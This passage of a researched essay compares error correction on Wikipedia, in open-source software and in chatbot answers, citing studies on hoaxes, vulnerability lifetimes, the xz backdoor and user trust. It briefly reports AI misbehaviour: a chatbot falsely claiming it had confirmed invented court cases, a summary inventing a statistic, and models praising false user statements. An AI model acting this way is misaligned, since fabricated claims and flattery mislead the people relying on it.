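That finding is weaker than they suggest, because detection is partly luck. Even if every view had the same chance of exposing a hoax, hoaxes that happened to go unnoticed would both last longer and collect more views. Differences in quality would strengthen the pattern, since a well-made hoax outlasts a clumsy one with the same traffic.

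Hoaxes with more views per day tended to disappear sooner, but the correlation between daily views and survival time was only −0.23. A correlation of −1 would mean that the busier of two pages always lost its hoax first, and 0 would mean that traffic made no difference. Traffic ranged from a median of three views a day to more than 100 for the top 1%. With that much variation, the correlation would be roughly −0.7 if only readers caught hoaxes and every view was equally likely to expose one.

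Several things could explain the gap. Hoaxes may vary greatly in how easy they are to detect. More convincing hoaxes may also attract more readers, which would offset the difficulty of spotting them. Or many of the people who caught the hoaxes may have found the page through a list of new articles, a link or another editor's tip, rather than as ordinary readers. The data can't separate these explanations, and all three are probably true to some extent.

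The same figures give a rough estimate of the detection rate. A hoax that has survived its first day has an even chance of surviving another month, which at three views a day brings about 90 views. If all views counted equally, about one in 130 would lead to a flag. That is several times higher than the one in a thousand used to illustrate the theory. But the estimate includes detections by experienced editors, leaves out hoaxes that were never caught, and concerns invented articles, which are probably easier to doubt than one wrong word in a genuine article. The detection rate must also have been far lower for the 375 hoaxes that had more than 1,000 views each, 24 of which had more than 10,000. An average rate therefore describes individual hoaxes poorly, as the theory predicts when some errors are easy to detect and others hard.

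### Errors that arrive without an edit

When a journal retracts a paper because of fraud or a serious mistake, the Wikipedia pages that cite it don't change, so even editors who watch those pages closely have no new edit to check.

Shi, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, found 833 retracted papers cited on 900 pages of English Wikipedia, making 1,181 pairs of a paper and a page. They searched more than 800,000 old versions of those pages. In 51.5% of the pairs, an editor had cited the paper before it was retracted. In another 20.1%, an editor had added it after the retraction without mentioning that it was retracted. These two groups, 71.6% of the total, needed repair. In the rest, the page mentioned the retraction from the start, for example because it was describing a scandal.

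The researchers measured repair time from the point when a paper was both retracted and cited on the page. The median was 1,344 days, or 3.68 years. Many of the citations were still unrepaired when the study ended in October 2024, and the statistical method allows for that. Retraction Watch's *Some Wikipedia citations to retracted papers persist for years, study finds* (2026) gives the medians by field: 228 days in the physical sciences, 2,720 days in the life sciences, and 1,846 days, or just over five years, in the health sciences, where a wrong claim is most likely to hurt somebody.

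Some of this slowness comes from a strict definition of repair. Shi and colleagues counted a citation as repaired only if an editor had removed it or put a warning in the main text. They excluded the notices that a program called RetractionBot adds to the reference list at the bottom of the page, because they reasoned that many readers never get that far. The bot had flagged 59% of the citations before they were repaired or the study ended, so a careful reader would often have had some warning earlier than the median suggests. A sentence that cites a retracted paper may also still be true, since other research may support the same claim.

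Still, the failure is in one particular step, getting news of a retraction to each page that cites the paper. Somebody has already found the problem, usually at great effort, and the retraction is in a public database. More readers don't help much, since people who just read the article can't see that the paper was retracted. The researchers estimate that articles with such citations had received more than 250 million views by October 2024, although most of those visitors will never have looked at the sentence in question.

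Editors tended to properly repair citations sooner when RetractionBot had flagged them. The bot's notice gives editors a visible sign, which they otherwise lack, that something on the page has become wrong. The flags were not assigned at random, so part of the difference may have other causes. Editors also repaired citations sooner when people had discussed the paper more on Twitter before its retraction, or when the paper was free to read. They were slower to repair citations of papers with many academic citations, perhaps because they hesitate to remove a source that looks so authoritative.

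Wikipedia articles can also contradict each other without any edit drawing attention to the error. In 2025 Sina Semnani and colleagues estimated in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* that at least 3.3% of the facts on English Wikipedia contradict another fact on the site. They took a random sample of facts, had an AI system search for passages that conflicted with them, and had people check the results. At least one statement in each contradiction must be wrong, but both may look fine to readers who don't open the other article. The 3.3% is a minimum because it leaves out errors that the search missed and errors that nothing else on Wikipedia contradicts.

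### When an error spreads to other sources

In May 2005 an anonymous user created a Wikipedia biography of the American journalist John Seigenthaler that falsely claimed he "was thought to have been directly involved in the Kennedy assassinations". Seigenthaler had worked for Robert Kennedy and been his friend. The claim stayed up for about four months, until a friend of Seigenthaler's happened to find the article and told him. Many people, above all Seigenthaler, could have refuted the claim at once, but few had any reason to look at the article. Two websites that had copied the biography kept the claim for three weeks after Wikipedia removed it.

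Wikipedia tightened its rules afterwards. From January 2006 only registered users could create articles, and patrolling followed in 2007. These changes, prompted by earlier embarrassments, partly explain why hoaxes were detected quickly in the study by Kumar and colleagues.

Copies of an error can also make it harder to remove from Wikipedia. In 2008 a student edited the article on the coati, a South American relative of the raccoon, to say it was also called the "Brazilian aardvark", a name he had made up. Eric Randall recounted in *The New Yorker* in 2014 that newspapers and a university press book repeated the name, and that the Wikipedia article eventually cited a newspaper as its source.

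Each time, someone adds a false statement without a source. A journalist takes it from Wikipedia, usually without saying so, and an editor later looking for a source finds the journalist's article and cites it. The magazine Input describes the same loop in another hoax, about a student named Alan MacMasters. In 2011 a friend credited him on Wikipedia with inventing the electric toaster, and supplied an invented life story and a doctored photograph. The hoax lasted about a decade.

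The rule about sources had let editors remove fibs without knowing any philosophy, but once the loop has closed, it helps keep false claims in place. An editor who doubts the "Brazilian aardvark" finds a respectable newspaper in the footnote, and if they delete the name, a careful colleague may well restore it. To get rid of it, an editor has to use the page's history to show that the name appeared on Wikipedia before it appeared anywhere else. Tracing an invented animal name to the private chat in which it first came up would be much harder.

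Some falsehoods spread beyond Wikipedia before editors catch them. Wikipedia had an article on Jar'Edo Wens, a supposed Aboriginal god, and editors discovered only in March 2015 that he was invented. By then, a nonfiction book had listed him as a real god and a novelist had used the name for a character, as Kumar and colleagues report, and deleting the article changed neither book.

### The errors that remain

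All of these studies share a weakness, which is most obvious in the hoax data. The sample of 21,218 articles includes only those that somebody had caught. Hoaxes that no one ever doubted would be the longest-lived, and leaving them out makes detection look faster and more complete than it is. Kumar and colleagues confirmed that such hoaxes existed when they ran their program over Wikipedia's full history and it found some that nobody had caught before.

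Careful human review can miss planted errors. Wikipedia editors award "good article" status for quality, and an article on the "Bicholim conflict", a war that never took place, held that status for about five years before someone exposed the hoax in 2012.

The hoax study also leaves out false statements in otherwise sound articles, such as the one about Seigenthaler or a wrong dose. Wikipedia has no label for them that a researcher could search for. Magnus's fibs were of this kind, and about half of them lasted two days, whereas only about 10% of the known hoaxes lasted more than an hour after patrol. The two figures aren't comparable, because Magnus counted every fib he planted and the hoax study could include only hoaxes that somebody had found. But Magnus tested only a few fibs, all about the lives of philosophers, and except for the one about Hume's wrestling, they stayed up for at most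 two days. Nobody knows how many of the uncorrected ones would have lasted for years. A false dose in a medical article might last longer than a false hobby in a biography, or it might be corrected sooner.

Repair also changes the kinds of error that remain. Magnus points out that editors mostly delete what looks implausible, so the falsehoods left for readers are the ones that look right. If nine in ten added claims are false, and editors delete 95% of the false claims and no true ones, about a third of the remaining claims are still false, and all of those sound plausible. If only one in ten added claims is false, the share falls to about one in 180. Readers gain little from judging plausibility themselves, because editors have already done so. Popular myths are especially likely to survive. Magnus expects editors who believe a myth to keep improving it until the article contains its most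 plausible version.

The best-known figures on Wikipedia's overall accuracy come from a comparison that the journal *Nature* published in 2005. Experts looked for mistakes in articles on the same scientific topics in Wikipedia and the *Encyclopædia Britannica*, and found 162 in Wikipedia and 123 in *Britannica*. *Britannica* disputed the method, and *Nature* stood by it. Magnus calculated from the raw data that Wikipedia averaged 3.9 errors per article and *Britannica* 3.0, but that Wikipedia varied more. It had more articles with no errors, and also two that were worse than any in *Britannica*. An encyclopedia that let anyone publish and corrected mistakes afterwards was thus fairly close in accuracy to one that paid editors to check articles in advance. These figures are old and predate patrolling.

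### What a chatbot provider could copy

Much of the repair work on Wikipedia is done by a small group of people who check changes on purpose, with the help of programs. Although each private answer has only one reader, a provider could pay people to do something similar with stored answers, and it wouldn't need 10,000 readers for each one. Going by the experiment with pairs of articles, these checkers would do better with background records than with the text alone.

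A patroller on Wikipedia can concentrate on the few words that someone has just changed, because others have already had the chance to question the rest of the article. This part of Wikipedia's error correction is harder to copy for private AI answers, because each answer is entirely new and has no earlier version to compare it with. The provider would have to create a comparison, for instance by collecting many answers to the same question and looking for the ones that disagree.

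Error correction on Wikipedia depends on its editors as well as its records. In *It took me years to write it* (2023), a blog post about his second experiment, Magnus recalls a talk in which the computer scientist Jim Hendler compared the alarm about generative AI with the earlier alarm about Wikipedia. Hendler's point was that people had not just got used to Wikipedia, but that its editors had also changed their culture and practices to deal with at least some of the complaints. Magnus adds that something like ChatGPT "doesn't have culture and practices in the same way", and he leaves open whether engineers can refine it enough to make up for that.

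## Bug finding in open-source software

Programmers already relied on readers to correct shared texts before Wikipedia existed. Anyone may read, copy and change the source code of open-source software, and a project's version history records who changed which lines and when.

The best-known argument for working this way comes from the programmer Eric Raymond's *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* (1997). Raymond had believed that important programs needed a small group working in isolation and releasing new versions rarely, as if they were building a cathedral. Linus Torvalds, who started the Linux operating system in 1991, instead took contributions from almost anybody and sometimes released more than one version a day. In the chapter *Release Early, Release Often*, Raymond argues that this worked because, with enough testers and co-developers, "almost every problem will be characterized quickly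 and the fix obvious to someone". He shortens this to "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", which he calls Linus's law.

By "eyeballs", Raymond meant people who run the program and work on it, which the short version leaves out. He notes that these people select themselves by being interested enough to learn how the program works and attempt a fix, so they should detect errors at a much higher rate than people who happen to open a web page. Torvalds corrected him on one point, saying that the person who finds a problem is often not the one who understands and fixes it. He thought finding it was harder.

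Raymond's evidence is mostly that Linux worked. If the law were false, he argues, such a complex program would have collapsed under its undiscovered bugs. That is a fair argument about bugs that make a program crash, because every user is a tester for those. It says much less about vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker can use, since a program with a vulnerability may run perfectly until somebody attacks it. People who cite the law to argue that open-source software is secure need four things to be true:

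1. Anyone can read the code.
2. People do read it, including the dull parts.
3. Some of those readers know enough to recognize the flaw.
4. The fix reaches the people who run the program.

An open-source license guarantees only that people can read the code.

### When many people change the same file

Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams tested Linus's law on Red Hat's version of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Meneely gives the full design in his 2011 dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*. In the 16 months before that version's release, 557 developers changed 10,454 files. Meneely then searched public security databases and found that 284 of these files, or about 3%, later needed a patch for a vulnerability reported between 2005 and 2010.

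An average of 5.0 developers had changed each vulnerable file, compared with 2.2 for the other files. Among files that nine or more developers had changed, 44.4% were vulnerable, compared with under 3% of the rest. But only about 60 files had that many developers, and they accounted for 9.5% of the vulnerable files. The pattern was similar in two other projects, the programming language PHP and the network tool Wireshark. In all three, files that six or more developers had changed were at least four times as likely to be vulnerable.

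The extra developers may not have caused the vulnerabilities, so this finding does not necessarily contradict Linus's law. Complicated files attract more developers and also offer more chances for mistakes. Developers had changed the vulnerable files 14.2 times on average, and the others 4.0 times. Also, Meneely could count only the vulnerabilities that somebody had found. If people look harder at files that many developers have changed, they will find more vulnerabilities there, roughly as Raymond would expect.

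Extra contributors could still do harm, because they add errors as well as catching them. Suppose each contributor to a file adds one error a year and has a 5% chance of catching each error that the others add. With three contributors, about 2.7 errors a year get through. With nine, the number is 6.0. It peaks at about 7.5 with 20 contributors, then falls to 0.6 with 100. On these numbers, Linus's law holds only when a file has a large number of contributors, and very few files do. The calculation also favors large groups, because it assumes that everyone keeps checking everyone else's work however large the group gets. People who read a file without changing it can only help, but Meneely's data don't include them.

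Contributors also have to know what the others are assuming. One programmer may write a function that is safe only if the caller has already checked the length of the data, and a newcomer may then use it without checking. Each piece of code looks fine by itself. Three contributors form three pairs who might misunderstand each other, and nine form 36.

Several follow-up studies by Meneely and colleagues, summarized in the Rochester Institute of Technology's list *Publications*, support this explanation. They traced 68 vulnerabilities in the Apache web server to 124 changes that contributed to them. A change was twice as likely to contribute to a vulnerability if its author was new to that code. In a Cisco networking product, larger teams and steady team growth came before better quality, while accelerating growth came before worse quality. This suggests that the trouble comes from adding newcomers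 too fast rather than from the size of the team.

A 2014 study on the same list comes closer to testing the effect of readers. It covers 159,254 code reviews in Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based. Files that more developers had reviewed were more likely to be vulnerable, even after adjusting for file size. This doesn't prove that reviewers do harm, because risky changes may attract more reviewers. But files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews that fixed vulnerabilities, so the reviewers' experience seems to have mattered more than their number.

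### How long vulnerabilities last

Raymond's careful version of the law says that people characterize problems "quickly". In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) measured how quickly, using 5,914 vulnerabilities fixed in 11 open-source projects. The version history gives the date of each fix, but usually nobody has recorded which change introduced the flaw, so the researchers estimated when it was introduced from the history of the code that the fix touched. They checked their method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origins had already been traced. Individual estimates were often wrong by more than a year, but on average they overstated a vulnerability's lifetime by only 117 days.

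The average vulnerability had been in the code for 1,501 days, or about four years. The projects differed widely:

| Project | What it is | Average (years) | Median (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | web browser | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Firefox | web browser | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Linux | operating system kernel | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| OpenSSL | encryption library | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| PHP | programming language | 7.9 | 7.3 |
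| tcpdump | network tool | 8.7 | 8.9 |

Ranking these projects by how many people read their code would be a mistake, because vulnerabilities last longer in projects whose code is older in general. Programmers may also replace a browser's code often for reasons unrelated to security.

The lifetimes roughly follow an exponential distribution, so a vulnerability's chance of being fixed in the next year is about 22% whether it is new or five years old. On Wikipedia, by contrast, editors caught most hoaxes almost at once and the rest only slowly. One reason may be that programmers catch many easy errors before the code is released, so those errors never enter the data.

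Lifetimes also increased by about 43 days per year. Alexopoulos and colleagues think it unlikely that the increase came from programmers clearing out old flaws faster than they added new ones, because that would have changed the shape of the distribution, which stayed the same. Automated testing made no visible difference to lifetimes either. From about 2016, many open-source projects used fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of unusual inputs to software to see whether it fails. In Linux, the kinds of flaw that fuzzers are best at finding lasted as long as the others, at least until 2020.

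Other measurements also show long delays. *Is open source security a myth* cites a median of at least 2.6 years for flaws in the original code of the operating system OpenBSD, and concludes that this seems to refute Raymond. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* reports that half of the vulnerabilities in its sample stayed unfixed for more than a year. For ordinary bugs in the Linux kernel, Qu (2026) gives an average of 2.1 years, less than half the table's figure for Linux vulnerabilities. The methods differ, but a gap in this direction is to be expected, because ordinary bugs annoy people, who then report them.

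So "quickly" is wrong for vulnerabilities. Publishing code could still be useful, because flaws in closed software might last even longer. As with the Wikipedia hoaxes, these studies include only vulnerabilities that somebody eventually found.

### Heartbleed and the xz backdoor

OpenSSL is a library of reusable code that much of the web relies on for encryption. At the end of 2011, a contributor added a feature that lets one computer send another a short message and get it back, to confirm that the connection still works. The new code used the sender's stated length without checking it against the actual message, so a server could send back other data from its memory, including passwords and encryption keys. Another developer reviewed the change but missed the problem, and the faulty version came out in March 2012. Researchers at Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found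 the flaw, which became known as Heartbleed, and disclosed it in April 2014.

Anyone could have read the code during those two years, and specialists know to look for this kind of missing check. But OpenSSL had only one full-time developer, and few outsiders had a reason to study the file. Hundreds of millions of people used OpenSSL without knowing it, and only a tiny fraction of them read the code. Those readers are the n in the formula for detection. Heartbleed was even found fairly quickly compared with other OpenSSL vulnerabilities, which lasted a median of almost seven years.

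More reading might not have caught the backdoor in xz Utils, a set of compression tools included in most versions of Linux. One unpaid maintainer had looked after the project for years. Someone using the name Jia Tan made useful contributions for about two years, became a co-maintainer, and in early 2024 released versions containing a hidden way into the machines that ran them. Parts of the backdoor were disguised as test data and another part was only in the packaged release, so someone who read only the ordinary source code would have missed it.

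Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who was testing something else, noticed that logins were taking about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to xz and announced his finding on 29 March 2024, before most Linux users had received the new versions.

Freund's discovery was lucky, and it would be rash to rely on such luck, but the open code helped. He knew how fast a login should be, could reproduce the delay, and could trace it into the files. After his announcement, other people could examine the same files. If the software had been closed, he might have noticed the delay and gone no further.

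### AI tools as readers

AI models now read a great deal of code. When someone discloses a vulnerability, it normally gets a number in a public catalog called CVE. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 of these entries for 2026 by 13 November. The next morning another tracker had 97,664, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to people searching code with AI. VulnCheck credits only 442 entries, about 0.5%, to Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and runs a bug-finding program called Glasswing. Much of the rest comes from other companies and researchers who use AI tools.

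People looked much harder for vulnerabilities in 2026, so a higher count doesn't mean that software got worse. Counts also rose for closed software. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that Microsoft, whose main products are closed, issued 1,415 security advisories in October, compared with about 100 a month before June. A company can run an AI model over its own private files, since the search requires only a text that stays the same while the model reads it and someone's permission to read it.

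Attackers use only a small share of these flaws. VulnCheck reports that the share has stayed at about 1.4%, and *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) gives a similar figure for flaws discovered by AI. Security researchers at Cisco Talos found that published vulnerabilities rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of flaws used in attacks rose 37%. VulnCheck and Talos are probably counting different things, because with a constant share, the number of attacked flaws would also have doubled. Either way, many of the newly published flaws have not yet been used in an attack. That could change, as Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) finds that AI is changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery.

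Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through the old code. Alexopoulos and colleagues had similarly predicted that an effective fuzzer would first find many very old flaws, raising the average age of fixed flaws, and later catch new flaws soon after programmers add them. Fuzzers left no such pattern in Linux. If AI tools produce this pattern, it should be visible in the version histories within a few years.

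### When repair is the bottleneck

Much of this work no longer fits Torvalds's view that finding a problem is harder than fixing it. In November 2026, VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that its models have found, and counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. By that count, about 4% had been fixed. The true share could be higher, because some of the reports were probably recent and maintainers may fix a flaw without anyone updating the ledger.

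A backlog can grow quickly even if maintainers are only slightly too slow. Suppose a project's volunteers can check and fix five reports a week, and eight arrive. After a year, 156 reports are waiting, and a new one that joins the end of the line will wait about 31 weeks. Finding flaws faster makes the line longer without making the software safer, unless someone puts the dangerous ones first. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, recommends prioritizing flaws by whether attackers are using them, whether the affected machines are exposed, and how much an attack could damage the business.

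The last of the four claims, that fixes reach users, can fail even when repair is fast. On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), AI found first. An estimated 70% of websites run PHP. The developers had to prepare fixes for four versions of the language, and each website's operator then had to install the right one. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fix, and how to check that it was installed. Amazon had recorded an attempted attack four days before the fixes came out.

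A public note about a software vulnerability can help attackers find it, whereas a note on Wikipedia's discussion page that a dose is wrong can only help readers. Researchers therefore usually report vulnerabilities to the maintainers in private and publish once there is a fix. Until then, a few people handle the error out of public view, much as an AI provider handles a complaint. But afterwards anyone can read the old code, the new code and often the discussion.

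AI can also help prevent bugs. In formal verification, someone writes a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, and another program checks every step. This used to be extremely slow. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. Anthropic announced in October 2026 that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. One proof shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

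Anyone can rerun the checker on a proof like this, so it doesn't matter how many people have read the code or how good they are. The proof covers only the property it states, so a program can be proven memory-safe and still calculate the wrong dose. It also covers only one version of the code, but every copy of that version is the same, so a single proof protects everyone who uses it.

### What code has that an AI answer lacks

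Programmers can check code by running it. After fixing a bug, they can add a test that fails on the old version and passes on the new one, and a computer will repeat the test after every later change. If someone reintroduces the bug, the test fails again. Advice such as "take one tablet daily" can't be checked this way. A person or a program has to compare it with a medical source, which may itself be wrong.

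Providers can do something similar by putting the same question to each new version of a model. But if the model gives the wrong schedule for methotrexate 4% of the time, a single test will usually miss the problem. If the provider asks the question 100 times, the chance of missing it falls to 1.7%. Even then, a model that does well on one wording may do worse on others that patients use.

Chatbot users are also poorly placed to report errors. In a chapter he added to his essay in 2000, Raymond says that users who can't see the source code often write bug reports that aren't very useful, because they tend to describe only surface symptoms. A programmer who can see the code may be able to point to the faulty line. The patient can report that the chatbot told him to take the drug daily, but he can't see why it did.

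Open-source projects have maintainers whom outsiders can reach and numbered versions, so everyone can discuss the same code. Anyone who thinks a maintainer has wrongly ignored a bug report can copy the code, fix the bug and publish the result. A user who disagrees with an AI provider can copy only the answer.

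## Experiments on whether one user notices a wrong AI answer

If nobody else sees an AI answer, the person who asked for it is the only human who can catch its mistakes. Illingworth (2026), in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, describes a lucky case. In April he asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude to summarize a paper he had written with a colleague, and the summary said that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was about poetry workshops for people with mental health needs in Manchester and for refugees and asylum seekers in Bristol. It didn't look at memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in it.

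Illingworth says he caught the mistake only because the paper was his. The summary had the confident tone of an abstract, and he points out that a precise figure makes a sentence feel checked. Another researcher in the field would have seen nothing wrong in the text and would have had to open the paper to find the error. The detection rate for this error was close to 100% for the two authors and probably close to zero for everyone else. Authors seldom need a summary of their own paper, and people generally ask chatbots about things they don't already know.

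### Magnus's five methods

Magnus, the philosopher who planted false sentences in Wikipedia, has also studied how readers decide whether to believe a claim they find online. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, takes five common methods from his earlier paper on Wikipedia and argues that chatbots frustrate all of them:

1. Authority: believing a claim because it comes from an established source.
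2. Plausibility of style: believing it because the author writes like someone who knows the subject.
3. Plausibility of content: rejecting a claim that is too wild to be true, or accepting one that sounds right.
4. Calibration: testing the source on something you already know, and trusting it on the rest if it passes.
5. Sampling: consulting several sources and believing what more than one of them says.

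Magnus argues that a chatbot can't be an authority because it models only how people use words, not the world those words describe. Style is also a poor guide to expertise. People who can write like a physicist have usually learned some physics, but a program trained to imitate text can produce the style without the knowledge.

Users can still notice some errors because the answer is implausible. ChatGPT once told Magnus that the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. But a claim that sounds plausible deserves less trust from a chatbot than from a person. People usually signal when they are guessing, but Magnus thinks a chatbot's confident or timid wording is unrelated to how well founded its claim is.

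Readers can test a human source on a topic they know before trusting it on one they don't, because it would be a coincidence if the source's knowledge ended exactly where theirs does. ChatGPT gave Magnus fairly good answers about inductive risk, a much-discussed topic in philosophy, but often terrible ones about the closely related James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a label that only a handful of papers use. A reader who had tested it on the first topic would have been wrong to trust it on the second. The test itself also did harm, because ChatGPT replied that it had no information when Magnus asked about the thesis at the start of a chat, but produced several paragraphs when he asked after questions about inductive risk.

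Magnus thinks that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once. He recalls two American lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had confirmed them in legal databases, which it could not consult.

### Chatbots that search and cite

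Magnus's example comes from ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023. A chatbot that searches the web could find the few papers on the thesis and link to them. Illingworth reports that he almost never gets invented references anymore. The errors he sees now are mostly summaries that claim more than a real source does, such as by presenting a correlation as a cause. These errors are harder to notice because the source exists and is about the right subject.

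The claim that chatbots model only words is disputed. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on records of Othello games and found strong evidence that it represented the state of the board when it recommended a move. Magnus replies that a chatbot's training text also includes the history of the game and analysis of Shakespeare's play, so a model of the board would be only a small part of its model of discourse, and the rest could interfere. But this reply grants much of the point, since a model of the board inside a model of discourse is still a model of the board. It is also hard to see how AI systems could find real flaws in software, or write proofs that pass a mechanical checker, if they modeled only the way people talk about these things.

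Most of Magnus's argument doesn't depend on the disputed claim, though. Even if a chatbot has a good model of how methotrexate works, a patient who reads "once daily" can't tell from the prose that this answer is wrong.

Citations are a better answer to Magnus, because a user who opens the cited page can judge it by its authority. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six chatbots told to cite their sources gave at least one link in 85% to 98% of answers. But those that cited most often were not reliably the most accurate.

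Links seem to be much rarer in ordinary conversations. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analyzed 368,644 chatbot answers from 2023 to 2025, in conversations that users had shared publicly or agreed to contribute. About 32% of the answers appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, while only 1.3% contained a web address. Both figures are rough, because the method for detecting appeals to authority was right only about two thirds of the time and some links may have been lost when the conversations were saved. Still, a user who reads that "research shows" something usually gets no link to check.

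### How often people open the sources

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. Google showed an AI summary for 18% of their searches, and 88% of these summaries cited at least three sources. People clicked on a cited source in 1% of their visits to pages with a summary. When there was a summary, they clicked on an ordinary search result less often (8% of visits, compared with 15%) and ended their browsing on that page more often (26%, compared with 16%).

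The kinds of question that trigger a summary might explain some of this, although *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that the differences remained after controlling for features of the query. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) provides stronger evidence from a randomized experiment, in which 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension that hid Google's AI summaries from some of them for two weeks. On searches that triggered a summary, people who could see it clicked on 0.38 ordinary results per search, compared with 0.61 for those who couldn't. The summaries therefore cause people to look at fewer other pages, any of which might have contradicted the AI answer.

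In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions between October 2024 and July 2025 led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. About three quarters of the households that used ChatGPT in that period never followed a link from it. These figures understate how often people check answers that need checking, because many sessions involve no web search, and somebody who wants help with a letter has no source to open.

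Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, gave 12 students an explicit reason to check answers from nine AI systems by asking them to judge whether the answers were accurate. The students opened references most often with ChatGPT, and even then the click rate was only about 12%. The sample is too small for the exact rate to mean much, but the students mostly didn't check the references despite being asked to judge accuracy.

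In *Sources of Truth* (2026), an audit of English-language AI answers about mental health, the median answer cited 10 to 12 sources. Illingworth needs about two minutes to open a source and check one figure, so checking every source would take 20 minutes or more. Designers could make checking quicker. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) tried out mock-ups in which clicking a citation opens a panel with the relevant excerpt, so the user needn't search a long page for it.

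### What people do with wrong suggestions

The most informative experiment on high-stakes advice is by Bean, Payne and colleagues (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026). They gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a terrible headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

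When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time, and did worse than people without a chatbot. Chatbot users chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as people without one. Users did worse than the models alone partly because they left out symptoms. But the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, and many users didn't include it in their final answer.

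The study also gives a rough measure of how well people tell good suggestions from bad ones. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. If everything they listed came from the chat, they dropped about 44% of the wrong suggestions and about 31% of the correct ones. Choosing at random would have dropped 40% of each, so they were only slightly better than chance at telling the two apart.

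Two participants described almost the same symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The chatbot told one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. Because each participant saw only one answer, neither could notice the contradiction that would have shown something was wrong.

Some participants used Magnus's methods. One used a form of calibration, holding back a symptom to test the chatbot's suggestions against it. Another relied on style, explaining that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Some users also steered the conversation away from a mistake. The models date from 2024, and newer ones would probably make fewer errors, but Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether better models would lead users to make better decisions. The participants were also healthy people acting as patients, and a frightened patient might check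 the answers more or less carefully than they did.

Other experimenters have tried to make people more careful. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies, mostly experiments, and distinguishes skepticism (thinking an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (acting on it). Links to sources and visible inconsistencies tended to reduce reliance on wrong answers. Explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, perhaps because they make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check.

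General warnings had little effect. Medical students who saw the notice that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" followed its diagnostic advice about as much as students who didn't see it. Telling people where a particular system tends to fail worked better, and helped them find errors in three kinds of task. Expressions of uncertainty had measurable effects in some experiments, but in the real conversations Biswas and Lin studied, the odds of a user questioning an answer rather than accepting it were only about 10% higher when the answer contained them.

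None of the 18 studies compared high-risk topics with low-risk ones, so they can't show whether people check a drug dose more carefully than a film recommendation. Most also measured only whether people relied on an answer, not whether they noticed an error. A person may ignore a wrong answer without realizing it is wrong, or suspect an error and follow the advice anyway. Observing how people verify answers is harder. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) lost most of its recruits when they learned they had to install a tracking extension, and it didn't record which answers the remaining participants saw in other AI tools.

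### When the user holds the error

A user can also introduce the mistake, like the patient who believes that methotrexate is a daily drug. The chatbot then has to detect and correct the error, and the user has to notice the correction.

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested whether models object to false statements contained in a user's request. The statements came from academic exam questions, and the requests were in five languages. In one request, a student preparing for an exam asked for search terms related to the statement. In another, a professor asked for relevant papers. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, pushed back against the false statement in 65.3% of their responses. Models were more likely to object when asked directly whether the statement was true. They objected less when the user attributed the statement to a textbook than when the user attributed it to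 a friend.

Many of the corrections were easy to miss. Responses averaged 47 lines, of which only two or three contained pushback. In 29% of responses, the model both objected to the statement and praised or confirmed it, usually starting with the praise. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 60% of its responses.

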